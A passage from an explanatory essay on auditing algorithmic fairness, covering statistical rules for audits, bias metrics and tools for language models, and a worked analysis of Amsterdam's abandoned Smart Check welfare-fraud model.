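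Many auditors would note that the gap isn't statistically significant and pass the model. That rule makes a model more likely to pass when there is little data, because almost no gap is significant in a small enough group. Under a better rule, the model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it is here.

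Reliable answers require more people than many audits have. If both groups have rates near 50%, measuring the gap to within five points takes about 770 people in each. For a true positive rate, all 770 must have positive labels, so if only one in ten members of a group has one, the auditor needs records for about 7,700 members. For groups that will never be that large, an auditor can combine several years of data, provided the model hasn't changed, or have someone review individual decisions. Merging the group with a larger one would narrow the confidence interval but could hide the problem, as it did with the young loan applicants.

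### Publishing what was not chosen

A report should list every metric and grouping the team calculated, including those it rejected, with a reason for each rejection. This helps against both methods of fairness hacking, although readers have to trust that the list is complete.

Outsiders don't have to trust the team as much if it publishes the four counts in each group's confusion matrix. For two groups, that is eight numbers, from which anyone can calculate all the metrics in the COMPAS table and many more. Confusion-matrix metrics made up 80% of the uses that Putman and colleagues counted, so the counts would be enough for most of the fairness measurements that researchers make. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica's published data let other researchers check both sides' claims.

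The counts apply to only one threshold and don't cover individual or causal metrics. For very small groups, they could reveal facts about particular people, so the team can give them to an independent auditor who must keep them confidential.

Companies with bad results have little reason to publish them, as the shortage of published audits in New York suggests. A regulator or a large customer could ask for the plan before the audit and the counts afterward, and treat a missing result as a failure.

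## Choosing metrics for language models

An employer can ask a language model, software that writes text in reply to a prompt, to pick the best five of 50 applicants. The model is then making decisions, so the group, individual and causal metrics apply as before. If the employer puts the same model on its website to give career advice, the model writes open-ended text. That text contains no single prediction to compare across groups, and there is no label to check it against.

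### When the model makes the decision

An auditor can treat the applicants above the cut-off as positive predictions and calculate acceptance rates, or error rates if the employer knows who would have done the job well. Biased labels and missing outcomes cause the same problems as in any other classifier. Unlike with other classifiers, the employer can also state a fairness definition in the prompt. In *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024), this improved the group fairness scores of Mistral, Claude and GPT models on three standard datasets, though it generally lowered their accuracy. The instruction doesn't guarantee fair results, so the employer still has to measure them.

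Auditors often test hiring models by swapping the names on otherwise identical résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports such tests of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) strongly favoured White-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding names, and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) favoured neither. An audit of one model is therefore poor evidence about its successor.

Acceptance rates can be equal even when individual decisions depend on the name, so the auditor should also count how often changing only the name changes the decision. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

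The answer format an auditor requests can affect a language model's answers about as much as the name in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran ran name-swap tests in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

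*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored on two multiple-choice bias tests. The researchers varied only the format of the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer or its reasons first. For a typical model and topic, these two changes accounted for between 55% and 90% of the variation in the score, depending on the metric, and they changed how the models ranked. The paper also reports a 57-fold difference within a single topic, but that ratio is so large because it compares 0.122 with −0.002, which is close to zero. An auditor who uses only one format can't separate its effect from the model's, so it is safer to try several and report the range.

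### A swapped name in a request for advice

Suppose an auditor tells a model that Emma is good at biology and asks for a career suggestion, then sends the same prompt about Jack. The model answers "Emma could train as a nurse" and "Jack could train as a surgeon". The auditor now needs to measure how much the answers differ.

Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, adapted several measures of text similarity for this purpose. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order. If that series makes up a share r₁ of the first answer and r₂ of the second, then

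similarity = 2 × r₁ × r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

The auditor first replaces both names with the same placeholder, so that the names don't count as a difference. Five of the six words then match, and the similarity is 0.83. Suppose the answers had instead been "Emma could train as a surgeon" and "Surgery would be a good choice for Jack". Only one word matches, so r₁ is 1/6, r₂ is 1/8 and the similarity is 0.14. The metric therefore gives a higher similarity when the model recommends nursing to Emma and surgery to Jack than when it recommends surgery to both.

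Judging the content avoids this problem. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, had three other language models compare answers on four points: the substance of the advice, how capable it assumes the person is, its tone, and any needless comments about the person's group. They also trained a small model to produce answers that a scoring model preferred, which is a common way to make models more helpful. The answers became more helpful but did worse on all four points. One remedy they tried did well on multiple-choice bias tests but much less well on open-ended answers, so a good multiple-choice result is weak evidence about open-ended answers. The judging models may have biases of their own, so a person should check a sample of their verdicts.

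The swapped-name test resembles counterfactual fairness, and Demir and colleagues derive their version from that definition. But the test changes only the name, so it is attribute flipping. It is also a special case of individual fairness that treats the distance between the two prompts as zero.

One pair of answers proves little, because the model might suggest surgery for Emma on the next attempt. But if it suggests surgery in 60 of 100 answers about Jack and 35 of 100 about Emma, the 25-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Coding each answer as "surgery" or "not surgery" turns the text into a yes-or-no prediction, so the auditor can apply statistical parity.

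Similarity scores need the same kind of check. Bouchard reports average ROUGE-L scores of only 0.20 to 0.29 for open-ended pairs such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as", and concludes that models respond systematically differently to the two groups. The results tables don't show how similar two completions of the *same* prompt are. Randomness in the models' output could explain much of the difference, especially as the answers about men and women were almost equally positive in tone.

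### Stereotypes, representation and internal measures

Some metrics for generated text don't need pairs of prompts. The toxic fraction is the share of answers that a separate classifier rates as toxic, and the stereotype fraction is the equivalent for stereotypes. Both depend heavily on the prompts. In Bouchard's experiments, GPT-4o produced toxic text in 18.1% of its answers to deliberately provocative prompts, 0.3% of its answers to harmless ones and almost none of its summaries of conversations.

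A low toxic fraction doesn't show that a model treats groups equally, because all the toxic answers might concern one group. An auditor can calculate the fraction separately for prompts about each group, which applies statistical parity to the people the text describes. But toxicity classifiers more often label harmless text as toxic when it mentions minorities, so part of any gap between groups may come from the classifier.

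Another metric compares how often words from a list appear near words for women and words for men. It takes the logarithm of the ratio for each word and averages the results. If "nurse" appears twice as often near words for women and "engineer" twice as often near words for men, the logarithms are +0.69 and −0.69. The published formula averages these to zero, although the text contains two stereotypes. Reporting the result for each word separately avoids this.

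When a model makes recommendations, an auditor can measure who or what it recommends. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) asked three small open models to suggest universities for 360 invented students who differed in gender, nationality and wealth. Between 52% and 80% of the suggested universities were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The models tended to steer women towards social sciences and men towards engineering.

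Scoring such results requires a view of what good recommendations look like. Shailya and colleagues propose a score with one component that falls as the distance between the student's country and the university's grows, and falls faster for poorer students. At 7,000 kilometres, this component is 0.50 for a rich student and 0.001 for a poor one. A model can therefore raise its score by recommending nearby universities to poor students, which some of those students would consider unfair.

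Internal measures examine the inside of a model rather than its answers. For example, a language model represents words as lists of numbers, and a test called WEAT checks whether the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for female words than to those for male ones. Bouchard prefers to measure answers, citing research that found internal measures correlate poorly with harm in use. Internal measures also require access that an outside auditor may not have. They can help a developer look for the source of a problem, but they are a poor basis for calling a system fair.

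### What LangFair and FairLMs leave to the user

*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) found no clear agreement on which fairness definition to apply in which context. Bouchard proposes assessing a use case (a model together with the prompts it will receive) instead of the model alone. The choice of metric then follows a decision tree based on the task, whether the prompts mention protected groups, and what the people responsible for the system consider fair.

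| Task | Further condition | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | None | Toxicity and stereotype rates |
| | Prompts mention a group, and the answer should not depend on it | Also the similarity and tone of paired answers |
| Recommending | Prompts mention a group, and the list should not depend on it | Overlap and order of paired lists |
| Classifying people | Fairness means equal rates of positive predictions | Difference or ratio of those rates |
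| | Fairness means equal errors, and the decision helps people | False negative measures |
| | Fairness means equal errors, and the decision punishes people | False positive measures |

*LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software package based on this tree. For text, the package searches the user's prompts for words that refer to gender or race, creates the paired prompts, collects the answers and calculates the metrics. The search can miss many indirect signs of identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and résumés still revealed applicants' identities after the identifying details were removed. Users whose prompts contain none of the listed words should still test names and dialects.

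The most important condition is whether answers should depend on the group, and LangFair leaves the user to decide this. Bouchard's examples are career advice, which should be the same for everyone, and clinical guidance, which may legitimately differ by sex. For clinical guidance, the tree drops all paired comparisons, which is too broad. A clinic's chatbot should mention cervical screening to women but give men and women the same advice about a broken finger. Demir and colleagues classify each pair of prompts separately, as requiring the same answer, requiring different answers or allowing either. This works better for systems that handle both kinds of question.

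Bouchard also concludes that fairness risks vary more between sets of prompts than between models. The reported results often support this, but not always. On the provocative prompts, the toxic fraction ranged from 18% for GPT-4o to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a wider range than GPT-4o showed across all five sets of prompts. An organisation should therefore also compare models, using its own prompts.

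*FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, September 2026) describes a broader software library of the same name, with 33 internal and behavioural metrics, 14 methods for reducing bias, and 14 checks on test data and scoring tools. Before it runs a metric, the software checks that the model and data meet the metric's technical requirements. It also records the settings so that others can reproduce the score.

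The user must choose the metric and supply its inputs. WEAT takes lists of words, while equal opportunity takes predictions, true labels and each person's group. To audit a test dataset, the user must also name the protected attributes, set any score thresholds and provide a reference distribution, such as the share of doctors in the data who should be women. Half is defensible, and so is the actual share of women among doctors, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions. FairLMs can detect when a metric won't run on a model, but not when it is the wrong metric for the purpose.

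### Do the classical definitions carry over?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair in the sense of the classical definitions, even by a single nontrivial metric. They give a reason for each type of definition:

- Developers can't remove protected attributes from the training text without damaging it. If a story says that Alice grew up in Portugal and so found a trip to South America easy, deleting her origin destroys the point. Models can also infer a writer's age, location or gender from ordinary posts.
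- Group metrics need a population, and a general-purpose model has no particular one. A rule that accepts everyone with a degree satisfies statistical parity in a city where 40% of men and women have one, but not where 50% of men and 30% of women do.
- Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity, and no single measure suits medicine, lending and email.
- Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, which is hard enough to establish for one task.

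They add that combining fair parts does not always produce a fair system. Suppose two screening models each accept half of the men and half of the women, and an employer hires only applicants who pass both. If the models accept the same men but opposite halves of the women, the employer hires half of the men and no women. Similar problems can arise when a model writes text that is used in a later decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines hiring decisions based on language models' summaries of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. An auditor of such a system should test the final decisions as well as the summaries.

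The argument is a convincing objection to certifying a model as fair for every purpose, but a much weaker objection to measuring fairness in one use. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants for a particular job has a population, known groups and perhaps reliable outcomes, even if the model has many other uses. Bouchard's use cases are in effect a reply of this kind, and Anthis and colleagues also recommend evaluations for specific contexts. They acknowledge that their argument isn't mathematical and that it leaves open how far real systems can satisfy the metrics.

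Public chatbots are the hardest case because nobody knows in advance what people will ask. Bouchard suggests monitoring the chatbot's answers as they appear. Monitoring can reveal toxic text, but it can't provide a true positive rate for questions that have no right answer.

### When equal treatment is the wrong target

A model passes a swapped-name test if its answer stays the same when the name changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the right answer sometimes differs between groups. For example, American law has subjected men but not women to the compulsory draft, and an employer may have to make an exception to a no-hats rule for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignored all such differences could pass 32 of the 37 fairness tests for language models that they reviewed.

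Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the right answer to 1,000 questions distinguishes between two groups, and the right answer to the other 1,000 treats them alike. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was called for)

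Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 questions that don't. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness (600 of 1,000), which works much like recall, and 0.75 on the second measure (600 of 800), which works much like precision. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on tests that use these two measures. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. Given such prompts, some models denied that women were over-represented in an occupation, though they had correctly said so before.

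Four of the eight sets concern facts or law, and the other four concern values. One question asks whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or White Americans as management analysts, and the answer key lists Black Americans as correct. Many people would disagree, so a low score on such questions may reflect different values rather than ignorance. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the sets that match their purposes and not to average scores across sets.

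Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, reply that models can often identify relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked each model whether group membership mattered to the question before asking for an answer. Across ten models and the four sets about values, this approach gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompts.

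On the questions about recruitment, GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. In the first step, it judged group membership relevant to 97% of the questions, when the correct share was half. The figures imply that its accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment fell from about 44% to 14%. Overall accuracy also fell on one of the other three sets and rose on two. The method may reveal some hidden ability, but here it mostly shifted the model from tending to treat groups alike to tending to treat them differently.

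An auditor should therefore never report difference awareness alone. It was also the score most sensitive to question format in experiments by Tang and colleagues. Before testing, the auditor can sort a sample of real prompts by whether the group should affect the answer, and give a reason for each. Deciding whether department choice is a legitimate reason for a gap in university admissions takes the same judgement, but the auditor of a language model has to make it for each kind of request.

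## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 the City of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications and flag those that needed investigation. Caseworkers had previously done this screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It chose a fairness metric, tested the model, corrected it, tested it again on live applications and abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of the figures, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data for that report.

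### How Smart Check worked

An investigation is a burden even for someone who has done nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. A city adviser quoted in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) said more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

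The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an employee then checked whether the application needed investigation before a colleague began a full investigation, so some mistaken flags could lead to no more than a check of the file.

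The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor and thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other features but continued the project. The council's main objection was to the system itself, so no choice of fairness metric could have resolved it.

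### The first model's figures

Lighthouse Reports gives four rates for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants and 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was 39.60% for Dutch applicants and 33.33% for non-Dutch applicants. The model wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate, the share flagged among applicants who should not have been, was 25.86% for Dutch applicants and 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants.

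The rest of the confusion matrix can be calculated from these figures. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 177, or 43.88% of those whose applications needed no investigation. That group therefore had 177/0.4388 = 403 people, and the other 597 applicants did need investigation, a base rate of about 60%. Of the 530 people the model flagged, it flagged 354 correctly, so the true positive rate was 354/597, or 59%. The same steps give a base rate of 47% and a true positive rate of 44% for Dutch applicants.

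| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed investigation (TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, did not need it (FP) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, needed it (FN) | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, did not need it (TN) | 393 | 226 |

The verdict depends on the metric.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
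| False positives as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

Being flagged is a burden, so the higher true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is a disadvantage. Among applicants whose applications had real problems, those who were not Dutch were more likely to face an investigation. Only the false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, as it was for white defendants in the COMPAS dispute.

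The model was also not very accurate. It correctly classified 60% of Dutch applicants and 58% of non-Dutch applicants. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been correct slightly more often.

Lighthouse Reports doesn't name the dataset behind these figures. The ratio of 17.68% to 13.70% is 1.29, which fits the article's statement that non-Dutch people were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected in a later test on recent applications. But base rates of 47% and 60% fit only the past investigations that the city used for training and testing. The figures therefore most likely describe people somebody had already decided to investigate, not ordinary applicants.

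This matters because some of the metrics depend heavily on the base rate. Suppose the model kept the same true and false positive rates among ordinary applicants, and 7% of each group needed investigation. The false discovery rate would be 89% for Dutch applicants and 91% for the others. Dutch applicants would then do slightly better on the one metric where they had done worse.

### Why the city chose false positive share

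The city decided to equalize false positives as a share of all the people in each group, a metric Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

The catalogue of definitions by Makhlouf and colleagues doesn't include false positive share. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) does, as "False Positives/Group Size Parity", in a version of the Aequitas fairness tree. The handbook recommends it when an auditor knows little about true positives, false negatives or true negatives, because it requires only the number of false positives and the size of each group. That is a real advantage for a city that seldom investigates people it hasn't flagged. (The handbook is less reliable on equalized odds,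 for which it gives the formula for precision.)

The drawback is clear from how the metric relates to the false positive rate:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When the same share of each group is wrongly flagged, people who need no investigation face a higher risk in the group with the higher base rate, because they make up less of that group. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.70% to match the Dutch share. The 403 non-Dutch people per 1,000 who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

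Biased labels can also hide false positives. If caseworkers were wrong about one in ten of the 354 flags of non-Dutch applicants recorded as correct, the false positive share would be 21%, not 18%. The city adopted a metric based on wrongful investigations, but admitted that its record of which investigations were warranted was subjective.

Another team of data scientists at the City of Amsterdam chose the false positive rate instead, for a model that prioritizes reports of illegal holiday rentals. They generally trusted the labels and wanted to protect people whose homes did not warrant a visit. The rate was also easier to calculate because the city in principle investigates every reported address eventually. The team accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. By that standard, Smart Check's first model fails badly on the false positive rate (1.70), fails narrowly on false positive share (1.29)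 and passes on the false discovery rate (0.84).

### What the selection criteria would have advised

If the city distrusted its labels, it would have chosen statistical parity under the criteria of Makhlouf and colleagues. The first model clearly fails statistical parity, because it flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.5 times as often as Dutch applicants. But part of that gap may reflect a real difference in how often applications contained mistakes, for example if people find the forms harder in a second language.

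The city's own handbook recommends counterfactual fairness when the labels are not trusted. For Smart Check, that would have required a causal model of how nationality affects assets, housing and earlier benefits. A more practical first step would have been to improve the labels, perhaps by having several investigators judge the same files without seeing the applicants' nationality.

Trusting the labels would still have left a choice between two metrics. False positives are the more serious error here, but the choice in the survey's diagram also depends on whether precision or recall matters more. The city wanted a larger share of its investigations to find problems, so precision mattered more, and the diagram then leads to predictive parity. By that metric, Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage. However, the survey generally recommends predictive equality for decisions that impose a burden,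 and by that metric non-Dutch applicants were at a much larger disadvantage.

I would not resolve this by averaging the two.

 Predictive equality fits the city's stated concern better, because it compares people who should have been left alone.

The survey also recommends individual metrics where combinations of traits may matter. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of, say, migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

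### Reweighting and its side effects

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on recent applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

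The developers then reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

In a simplified example, two groups of equal size have base rates of 60% and 47%, so the overall rate is 53.5%. Reweighting multiplies the weights of the first group's positive cases by 0.535/0.60 = 0.89 and those of the second group's by 0.535/0.47 = 1.14, and adjusts the negative cases to match. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 53.5%, so the model is less likely to treat features associated with nationality as signs of risk. This reweighting assumes that the model should not learn the difference in recorded base rates.

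After the city's correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, the metric the city had chosen. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and the city made no attempt to correct other biases.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap widened after reweighting. The city told reporters that it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. Lighthouse Reports cautions that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own results, including the split between training and test data, so the size of these changes is less certain than their direction.

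### Must another metric get worse?

Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". The impossibility theorems don't imply this, because they rule out only exact equality. The first model was far from equality on all of these metrics, so there was room to improve several together.

Suppose a second check had corrected half of the first model's mistakes in each group, both the wrong flags and the missed cases.

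| Gap between groups, in percentage points | First model | Half the mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 1.1 |

Every gap shrinks, although the base rates are still 47% and 60%. This example is enough to show that "always" is wrong, even though correcting half of the mistakes would be hard.

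The reporters' claim better describes what happens when developers change who gets flagged without making the model more accurate. If the city flagged only the highest-scoring non-Dutch applicants, it would wrongly flag fewer of them, but the remaining flags would probably also be more reliable. The false discovery rate was already lower for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, so that gap would widen. Reweighting probably had a similar effect.

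### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Sources give different dates for the trial, ranging from April to August. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 men, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would give a gap of about two standard errors, which is less likely to be chance.

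Accounts of the model's performance also conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot led mostly to more investigations, and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more persuasive because it had the confusion matrices. But it notes that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same period for comparison.

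The threshold was probably too low. The developers had trained the model on data in which more than half of the cases were positive, so its scores were likely too high for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have corrected the gaps between groups.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

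Stopping was reasonable, given that the model had shown no clear benefit and its errors affected people with little money. But no pilot of 1,600 applications could have provided certainty, and the city did not require it of the alternative, which was to return screening to the caseworkers. The city had found in its own analysis that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
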